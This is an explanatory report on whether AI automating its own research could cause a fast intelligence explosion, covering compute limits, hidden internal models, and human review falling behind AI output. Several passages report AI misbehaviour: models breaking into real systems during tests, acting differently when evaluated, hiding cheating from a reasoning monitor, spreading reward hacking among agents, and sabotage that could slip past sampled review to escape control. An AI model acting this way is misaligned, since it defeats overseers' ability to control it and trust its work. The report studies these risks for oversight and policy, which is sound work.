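The inference may fail, though, because labour could matter a great deal up to some point and very little beyond it. A comment in the online discussion of *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a case in which researchers have already designed the best possible experiments, so adding researchers does nothing but adding chips still helps. Companies today could be close to that point or far below it, and the thought experiment can't show which.

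The forecasts of people on opposite sides of this argument are closer than their conclusions suggest. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software could become 100,000 times as efficient within a year on the same chips. Epoch AI's newsletter leans against an explosion, citing strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives about the same gain a 15% chance. A thousandfold gain would be much easier to reach, so neither forecast rules out several years of progress in a few months.

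### The slowest step

Experiments are one example of a more general limit on how much AI can speed up work. If AI does nine-tenths of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the job goes at most ten times as fast. Improving the automated part further doesn't make the job any faster until somebody speeds up the part people do.

Tadepalli built this limit into a model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The usual growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a star scientist. Tadepalli's model instead divides research into many tasks, some of which AI can't do no matter how many copies are running. As AI takes over more tasks, people can concentrate on the rest.

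With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, unlimited AI labour multiplies research capacity by about six if people still have to do half of the tasks, and by about 370 if they have to do a tenth. The limit therefore matters much less once people have to do only a few of the tasks.

For progress to run away, AI has to take over new tasks quickly and become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. The slower of the two determines the long-run outcome. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return, like r, that has to exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over new tasks, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, but only 1.07 for efficiency. Both estimates are very uncertain, and progress ran away in 49% of his simulations.

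Slow gains in efficiency therefore look more likely to stop an explosion than the tasks that only people can do. But Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, so it can't show that the supply of chips would keep up. Including them would presumably lower the 49%.

AI may also speed up some parts of the software much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the part AI can't improve. They suspect that AI will help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and least with new model designs.

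Present-day agents already seem to stall in this way. When METR asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, while people kept making gains with further work. The agents' result comes from a single run. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, describes something similar in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He says a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher a hundred times as productive, because its weaker judgement and its difficulty checking its own work hold the research back.

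Full automation would remove the steps that only people can do, unless a company still required human review, but the copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Trammell points out that more chips let a company run more experiments at once but can't shorten calculations that have to happen in sequence. If each round of experiments takes three days and depends on the one before, a company can run only fourteen rounds in six weeks, however many copies it has.

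To make software a thousand times as efficient in fourteen rounds, researchers would have to improve it by about 64% in every round. They could find and combine many smaller improvements in each round, but such gains often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had tested, the total gain was a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 they would have got if the separate gains had multiplied.

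## Development inside a company, without outside users or observers

A company can do everything described so far, from fine-tuning a model to running a million copies of it, without releasing anything. People draw two conclusions from this and often conflate them. The first is that outsiders would learn late that AI progress was accelerating. The second is that progress could be faster, because a company that improves AI with AI need not wait for a product launch, customers or revenue before it builds the next model.

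Whether governments get a warning and whether AI models can keep improving without customers are separate questions. A company could publish its research figures every day and still improve its models without any customers, so governments would be warned but the research would go just as fast. Another company could hide a model for a year and find that the model had stopped improving because it never encountered the problems customers would have brought.

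### How long the best models stay hidden

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicted that companies would put their most advanced systems to work internally before anyone else could use them. OpenAI had already kept GPT-4 internal for about six months and Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice, for more than a year. A company may gain more by using a strong model for its own research than by selling access to it.

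Apollo's follow-up, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), shows how far internal use has since grown. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. In OpenAI's research organisation, agents put in 5.7 workdays for every workday of a human researcher. The companies acknowledge that these internal agents are more advanced than their products.

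For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources, who were anonymous, described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain or control in internal tests. None of them quantified the difference in power, but some of what the models have done is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

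These feats show that the gap is real, but not how many months long it is. Competition can keep it short. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 only two months after Fable 5. But companies may withhold a model for longer if it seems more dangerous to them. Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

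Holding a model back keeps customers from misusing it, but doesn't protect the public from the model itself or from the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had made a similar point about safety tests. Carmakers crash-test a car before they sell it because the main risk is to the buyer. Many AI companies copied this approach and scheduled their tests before public release, but by then a model may have spent months doing research inside the company.

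### What a delay costs

If research goes ten times as fast as it does today, outsiders who learn of a company's progress six months late will be behind by what would take five years at today's pace.

In the two-year example near the start, a government that recognised the fourth improvement when it arrived would have about six weeks to act. If it saw every improvement six weeks late, it would have no time. If it saw them six months late, it would have seen only the first improvement by the point of no return, and that one took a full year and looked ordinary.

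Each week of delay leaves a government one week less to act, however fast the research moves. Losing six weeks would matter little if the government otherwise had three years, but it would use up most of a two-month window.

Outsiders can learn something about a company's models without a product release. The mathematical proofs revealed the strength of models that nobody outside could use. But although a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence about a model's reasoning, outsiders can't tell from it how much of the company's own research the model does, or whether that research is speeding up.

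### What outsiders can find out now

California requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice share model safety reports with its AI Office. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, existing mandatory schemes either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators a company must report. Pistillo and colleagues add that companies' model reports describe individual models at public release, so they don't show how much of a company's research is done by AI agents.

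Most of what outsiders know comes from figures that companies choose to publish. Anthropic reports the share of research work that AI leads, while OpenAI reports agent workdays and the share of research computing that runs coding agents. Nobody can combine these figures into one measure of how close the industry is to full automation.

The figures can also arrive late. Cunningham and colleagues cite the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's coding-agent share, which the company disclosed in July 2026 after six months of growth. If the share grew at a steady rate, it would have risen tenfold between even quarterly reports.

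Voluntary access can go deeper. METR spent three months embedded inside Anthropic, but most of the decisive evidence in its assessment is redacted.

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Some of the information, such as how a company divides its research spending among people, experiments and AI researchers, would help them judge whether an explosion is likely. Other figures, including the fraction of research contributions that come from AI and how fast algorithms become more efficient, would show that one had begun. Companies would also explain how they decide to use internal systems more widely, where those systems influence high-stakes research decisions, and what incidents the systems have caused.

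They also suggest that outside experts could evaluate a system before the company uses it internally, or work inside the company as auditors or supervisors. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants. If the window is only weeks, a resident auditor would be much more useful than periodic reports, because a quarterly report can leave a government up to three months behind. Testing before internal use would give the earliest warning, because the new system would not yet have done any research.

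Several bills before the US Congress would let officials issue emergency orders to AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues point out that officials can't intervene in a process they can't see. They want the federal government's AI standards centre to draw up a common reporting standard quickly. One of the metrics they propose is how much computing power AI agents can use for experiments without anyone's approval.

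### Does AI need customers in order to improve?

If a model has to work for real customers before it can get much better, a company can't make rapid progress in private. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, debated whether models need that real-world use to get much better.

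Narayanan argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An agent that books travel has to run into unusual cases before it can learn to handle them, and it meets most of them while working for real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people are reluctant to try out agents whose mistakes are expensive. A weak paragraph does a reader little harm, whereas a wrong purchase loses money, and he thinks this is why AI tools that write research reports were more useful than agents that shop.

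Cotra fears that companies will use AI almost entirely for AI research. They would sell enough to keep investors interested, but they wouldn't work hard on a good personal assistant now if one would be easy to build after an explosion in capabilities. Skills from games, programming and internal use might then carry over to other work. She suggests that ten million practice attempts at video games might cut the real examples needed to train an AI lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. People outside the companies would see little of this until a very capable system arrived all at once, perhaps after only a few years, which would be too little time for a robust policy response.

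Narayanan agrees that some executives have this strategy. But he thinks they have had to put far more effort into products than they wanted, and that much of the learning can only happen through use. He also predicts that the effect on the rest of the world will be gradual whatever happens inside the companies.

Cotra answers that they are asking about different events. The most cautious hospitals and law firms determine when AI takes over the last job, but they have little influence on where the first disastrous use occurs, because people who use AI illegitimately won't wait for regulators to approve it.

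### The evidence that would change their minds

Narayanan named several observations that would count against his view:

- skills learned in games carrying over to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations of the real world;
- an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell;
- a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that a company had developed purely or mostly in a laboratory;
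- internal records showing that AI companies were rapidly letting AI act as a team leader, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

He said the internal records would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. Cotra was less specific about what would change her mind. She treated the transfer of skills as the main test, and said openness about internal use could help show whether her fears were correct. If companies needed billions of examples for each job, she would expect harms to appear first in small forms that people could learn from.

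By late 2026, evidence from inside the companies gave Cotra's view more support than before. AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, and Pistillo and colleagues describe one project there in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction. But people still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, so AI does not have the broad authority that Narayanan described.

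The evidence on whether skills transfer from the laboratory to the real world supports Narayanan more strongly. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, observes that AI has advanced enormously in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity without coming close to transforming the work of lawyers, architects or salespeople. He attributes this to the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a practice environment and the world it imitates. However, the robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk using only simulation, and the real robot then walked without any adjustments. This meets Narayanan's demand for a real-world skill developed in a laboratory, but the skill is narrow, and Lee reports that the method works less well for many others.

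Narayanan bases his speed limit on the argument that AI has to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks. An AI company is such an organisation, and its task is AI research. Agents that do the research meet its unusual cases every day, and their mistakes seldom hurt a customer. His argument could therefore be right about law and travel but put almost no limit on AI that learns to build better AI.

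Revenue matters more over years than over weeks. A company needs customers or investors to pay for its next data centre. But a software intelligence explosion would run on chips the company already has, and a company with enough cash could go a few weeks without the income from those chips.

### Could a system that has never left the data centre outmatch people?

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument that the time to act couldn't be only weeks or months. Reed accepts that AI may take over AI research, but doubts that this would quickly produce superhuman ability in everything else. Reed argues that models become good at what they practise, and that companies lack the material for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of the code that programmers produce, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed therefore compares training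 today's models to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games.

Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples. Simulation doesn't help much either, because some of the facts it would need to reproduce don't exist yet. For example, nobody knows whether people will buy a new product until they have the chance.

The automated researchers would therefore have to judge their progress by internal tests. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, and Reed expects the automated researchers to produce systems that do very well on tests but disappoint in real use. He cites evidence that even in programming, where the tests should be best, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. He infers that policymakers may be wrong to worry so much about internal deployment.

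Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and now heads the Alignment Research Center, disagrees. He recently joined OpenAI's board but speaks for himself. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) summarises his argument that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans with very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He expects such a system to be good at learning from real experience, so it could leave the data centre and quickly pick up a job it had never practised, as a capable new employee does. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

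Reed doubts this could happen. To build a system that learns quickly in unfamiliar situations, AI researchers would have to compare different ways of learning, and he doesn't see how they could do that without a wide range of real problems. Human intelligence evolved amid such problems.

Neither side has a decisive test. Reed's argument is strongest for skills that depend on how other people react, such as negotiating, winning elections or running a large company. It is much weaker for hacking, programming and AI research, which a system can practise on computers all day. The Hugging Face break-in shows that such skills already work against real targets. These skills might be enough for an AI to escape a company's control, but it would probably need others to make the escape irreversible.

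If AI does have to learn those other skills through wide use, the company will progress more slowly and can't keep the system secret, because it must release the system to customers, who will see what it can do. If Christiano is right, a government can't count on a public trial period before the system becomes dangerous.

Christiano told Patel that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system, or the techniques for building it, would leak or be stolen. A rival could then continue the research even if the first company stopped. Christiano thinks companies' risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong, so insiders may also get warnings late.

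### Which research supplies its own feedback

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that models learn too poorly on the job to replace people. In his view, GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but still can't edit his videos. A human editor remembers last month's corrections and gradually learns what the employer likes. Patel says current models lack these basic learning abilities, which limits how productive they can be.

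Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he thought it was most of a decade away. He argues that AI research may not require the abilities that models lack. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, not only to prove conjectures, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or models smarter. A system that tries thousands of ideas and keeps whatever works is therefore more valuable to AI companies than to mathematicians, even if it never asks a profound question.

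Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, replied that someone has to choose a measure before a machine can improve a system's score on it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague aims into scores that a model can't cheat. Patel answers that some good scores already exist, such as the error in predicting unseen text, which the main training run is designed to reduce. Researchers could measure learning ability by timing how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or by testing whether an AI that had read only texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

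He adds that advances in AI often spread beyond the task that prompted them. Researchers invented the transformer for translation and later found it could also generate images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and these models proved useful in many other fields. He expects automated research to fit the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into one year.

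The different parts of the work vary a great deal in how quickly and reliably a company can score them without outside help:

| What researchers want to improve | Score available inside the company | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of training code | Running time, with a check that the output is correct | Very little |
| Prediction of text | Error on text the model has not seen | Whether the model can use what it has learned |
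| Mathematics and programming | Proof checkers and software tests | Whether the result is interesting or the code acceptable |
| Ability to learn | Time taken to master unfamiliar games | Whether the ability carries over to real jobs |
| Choice of research direction | Results of the research, often much later | What another direction would have achieved |
| Skill in law, biology or business | Tests written by experts | How clients, living cells or markets respond |
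| Obedience to the developers' intentions | Behaviour in tests | A model that behaves differently when nobody is testing it |

The first three rows cover much of the work that can speed up AI research, including the faster training code that AlphaEvolve found. A company could therefore make a lot of progress in private by using AI to build better AI, but its progress in biology would still have to wait for laboratory work.

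Patel's answer to Wu is also most convincing for these rows. It is less convincing for the ability to learn, because a system could become very good at learning games but still learn slowly in a law firm. Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about this same question of transfer, and the spread of reasoning models beyond mathematics only partly supports an optimistic answer.

The last row is the most worrying, because a company can't find out whether a model is trustworthy just by running more tests. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. Automated researchers could therefore get fast, accurate feedback on making their successors more capable but much poorer feedback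 on keeping them under control, so people would still have to look at what the systems had done.

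## When research output outruns human review

A company that automates its research gets more code, experiments and results whenever it adds copies of its AI systems or speeds them up. It can't expand human review nearly as fast, because it has to find and train reviewers, and they can't read much faster than before. The last of the five premises is that people will therefore check a shrinking share of the work and may notice a dangerous development too late.

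*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. The paper defines overseeing research as understanding it and using that understanding to control it, so a manager who approves code she can't follow isn't overseeing it.

Automation can widen the gap between research output and human review. There is more to check, and each decision matters more if the next model could be a much bigger jump in capability. The company may also employ fewer researchers, and those who stay may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that helps them spot errors. But automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs of their work and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would hardly accept.

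### A backlog that outgrows its readers

Suppose a company's reviewers can check 1,000 changes a month, and its AI researchers produce 1,000 in January. Output then doubles every month, while the number of reviewers stays the same.

| Month | Changes produced | Share the reviewers can check | Unread changes at the end of the month | Time needed to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | all | 0 | none |
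| February | 2,000 | half | 1,000 | 1 month |
| March | 4,000 | a quarter | 4,000 | 4 months |
| April | 8,000 | an eighth | 11,000 | 11 months |

If the reviewers read the changes in order, they won't reach a warning sign from the end of April until the following March. Hiring more reviewers would help little, since twice as many would delay the problem by one month and ten times as many by just over three.

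The reviewers could instead pick 1,000 changes at random each month. If one change in a hundred has a particular fault, they will see it about ten times, whether the AI researchers produce eight thousand changes or a million, so a small staff can still find common faults. But if April's output contains a single act of sabotage, they have a one-in-eight chance of reading it. The falling share of changes reviewed matters most for rare, serious acts, because a system might need only one of them to escape control.

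Real output has grown slightly more slowly than in this example. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that code commits (batches of changes to a program) by Anthropic's software engineers rose fivefold in six months, doubling about every two and a half months. At that rate, with a fixed review capacity, the share reviewed would fall to an eighth in about eight months.

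### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic has published the most evidence on how closely people supervise AI research. In an August 2025 survey of its employees, most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude and usually supervised it actively. A year later, the share of research work that AI did with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% in March to the 26% mentioned earlier.

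The 26% leaves out work that AI did under closer direction, so AI's total contribution is larger. It also doesn't measure how much of the work anyone checked afterwards. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats oversight of agents as a separate measurement. The 26% alone doesn't show that a quarter of the research went unreviewed, only that people directed it less closely.

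The better-known figure is that AI writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic approves. According to Stan, this share rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% by May 2026. An online post misstated the figure as 80% of Anthropic's engineers having "moved to agents", which State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected. The figure covers only code, which is just part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, from research.

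AI can also write a large share of code while raising productivity only modestly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in an October 2025 post that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write a lot of code of very little value. That code may still need checking. All the code in the 80% has passed some kind of approval, but the figure doesn't show how carefully anyone read it.

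A study of Anthropic's workforce comes closer to measuring the burden on reviewers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Agents' hours had first exceeded employees' hours in March, so the ratio was doubling about every two months. A Korean summary of the study, *Changes in Employment inside Anthropic* (2026), reports that the ratio had reached 19 to 1 in the research organisation. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

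People are still involved in this work. In the interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for human input. Employees also now use 22% of their sessions to manage agents, up from 10%. Hochstein, who writes about failures in complex software, connects this to an old lesson from safety research that automation gives people different work rather than less of it (*Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, 2026).

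The Korean summary also reports that Anthropic's engineers delete or reverse agents' code no more often than human code, which is some evidence that quality has held up. However, engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a company that reviewed less carefully might reverse fewer changes.

One recent case shows that evidence can go unnoticed in a company's records for months. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. The company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff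 noticed the omission only in August, while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic had held the evidence for about seven months. If the time to act is only weeks or months, a delay like that could use up all of it.

### Waiting for people or going on without them

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Ajeya Cotra describes a dilemma for companies. Having people check everything slows progress, but if people stop checking, they "hand the AIs the power to take over".

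Slow review is therefore a reason to expect a short window only if companies choose not to wait for it. If they waited, and this held software progress to twice its recent pace, the thousandfold gain in efficiency that took twelve weeks in an earlier example would take nearly two years.

The faster AI gets, the more a company gains by not waiting for people to respond. If a research step takes five days, one for the AI's work and four for a person to respond (the same proportions as in Anthropic's interactive sessions), leaving the person out makes research five times as fast. If a better model then does its part in a quarter of a day, the step takes four and a quarter days with the person and a quarter of a day without, so leaving the person out makes research seventeen times as fast.

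These numbers exaggerate what a company could gain today. An agent may be waiting because its user is asleep, busy with another agent, or writing new instructions rather than checking its work. Hochstein also notes that the study does not examine whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. But companies clearly stand to gain something, and the pressure to move fast already exists. In the study, one Anthropic employee described an "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible".

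Companies sometimes accept delays, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But that pause followed an attack on a real company, and routine review has to happen even when nothing seems wrong.

A law could require companies to wait. In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, point out that nobody has settled what makes such approval meaningful. In the backlog example, a proper review takes an hour and a half, but the staff could approve all of April's changes by spending eleven minutes on each. That would satisfy a rule that required only a signature, but the staff would no longer understand much of what they signed.

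A company could also pause for human review only before the most important decisions, such as starting to train a successor or giving agents wider access to its systems. Most of the research could then continue at full speed. This is probably the best way to reduce the conflict between speed and oversight, but it depends on knowing which changes are important. A small edit to the training data might affect a model's behaviour more than a large new program. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies examine past work to see how well their oversight performed, and track how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions.

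### AI reviewers

Companies will probably try to avoid the dilemma by having AI do the reviewing. Cotra says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all describe safety plans that rely more and more on AI as it improves. In *The Age of AI Developing AI*, a Korean news report (Jeong, 2026), Dawn Song says that people can no longer monitor agents without AI's help.

A company can copy AI reviewers as easily as it copies AI researchers, so it can have enough of them to keep up with the research. Moving half its AI researchers to reviewing would slow its research by only about 19%, assuming the exponent of 0.3 from Forethought's simulation, while waiting for human reviewers could slow it far more.

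Anthropic's response to the fourth break-in shows how much AI can read. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. At ten minutes each, a person working full-time would have needed more than 750 years to read the flagged transcripts. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four known cases are a small test, and they don't show how many incidents of an unfamiliar kind the search would miss.

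It is harder to tell whether people can trust the AI reviewers. If the reviewer and the researcher are copies of one model, they tend to share blind spots, so the reviewer may miss the researcher's mistakes. A company can also make a good monitor unreliable by training a model to satisfy it. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and colleagues rewarded a model for satisfying a monitor that read its reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

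Agents may keep cheating even when a reviewer catches nearly every cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that passed it, which the instructions forbade.

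Some agents worked alone and others shared a record of their teammates' code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. The results below come from several experiments, so small differences between the rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
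| A cheat marked as accepted, with a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat that had gone through an AI reviewer | 34% |

The AI reviewer in the last row approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected by the reviewer. One explanation is that the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test.

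Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it started to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%.

The 68% is the most worrying number for a company with a growing backlog. Most agents were still willing to copy the cheat after its acceptance was reversed, so late review may achieve much less than prompt review. As a cheat spreads, human reviewers can find it more easily by reading a random sample, but by then they have many agents' work to correct.

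The experiments don't show that every team of agents would behave this way. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task had a faulty test that no honest agent could pass. In the networks, the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The model also mattered a great deal. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company might therefore avoid much of the problem by training its models better, if it can tell whether the training worked.

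METR's review of Anthropic's safety case gives reason to doubt that companies can yet tell whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It relied partly on automated monitoring and code review, and it included Claude's own review of the risk assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were less reassured by the safeguards and alignment training.

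The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it can't establish how well the monitoring works. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

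If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, an intelligence explosion would remove the main source of safety, the limits on the models' capabilities, just when it mattered most. This could happen within months. The company would then have to depend on the monitoring and training that had reassured its reviewers less.

### How much could a computer check?

Mathematics is an example of a field where AI produces results in bulk and part of the checking is easy. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

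Suppose 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. For those, a mathematician would only have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. That would leave about 400 papers for people to read. If each took a specialist a week, reading them all would take about eight years of full-time work. Mathematicians all over the world can share that work because the papers are public, but only a company's own staff can read its secret research.

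Some AI research, such as making programs run faster, is almost as easy to check as a formal proof, and AI has become much better at it. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* describes an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4 made code run about three times as fast in May 2025. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

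Agents also do well on research problems that have a clear score. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that on one such problem, agents closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the target, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing.

A new training method takes more computing power to check. Reviewers may have to repeat the experiment, which uses as many chips as the original, and the result may be noisy. If they repeated every experiment, half of the chips for experiments would go to checking. Reviewers have no quick way to test a choice of research direction.

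If a computer verifies a formal proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem is true even if whoever wrote the proof was trying to deceive people. AI research mostly lacks this guarantee. A program can pass a speed test and still contain a hidden function that gives an agent access to other systems. Quick tests can confirm that a change does what the company wanted, but they seldom rule out that it does something else as well.

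Suppose, generously, that computers could fully check 99 of every 100 changes in the backlog example. The human reviewers could then keep up until output had grown a hundredfold, which would take between six and seven months. The changes left for human review would probably include many that affect whether models obey people, something companies can't yet test reliably.

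## How much AI research has sped up so far, and what follows from it

The schedules in earlier sections start from guesses about how much faster research would go if AI did all of it, which nobody can measure yet. But a measurement of how much faster research goes with AI helping has been available since November 2026.

Staff of the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They published their conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

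Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

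### The index behind the estimate

Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the score used earlier to compare models with similar bases. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time, including unreleased ones. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so by this measure Anthropic has been making about two years of its earlier progress per year.

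METR's estimate of the acceleration factor has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as its assumption about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

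The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster by comparison.

Progress may instead have jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support this reading, with the jump at Claude Mythos. But the unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes a one-time jump much harder to defend. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

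In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by a line 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one matches the scores quite well. The commenter guesses that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus about AI's share.

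The interviews show how AI might have helped. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and a third favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted.

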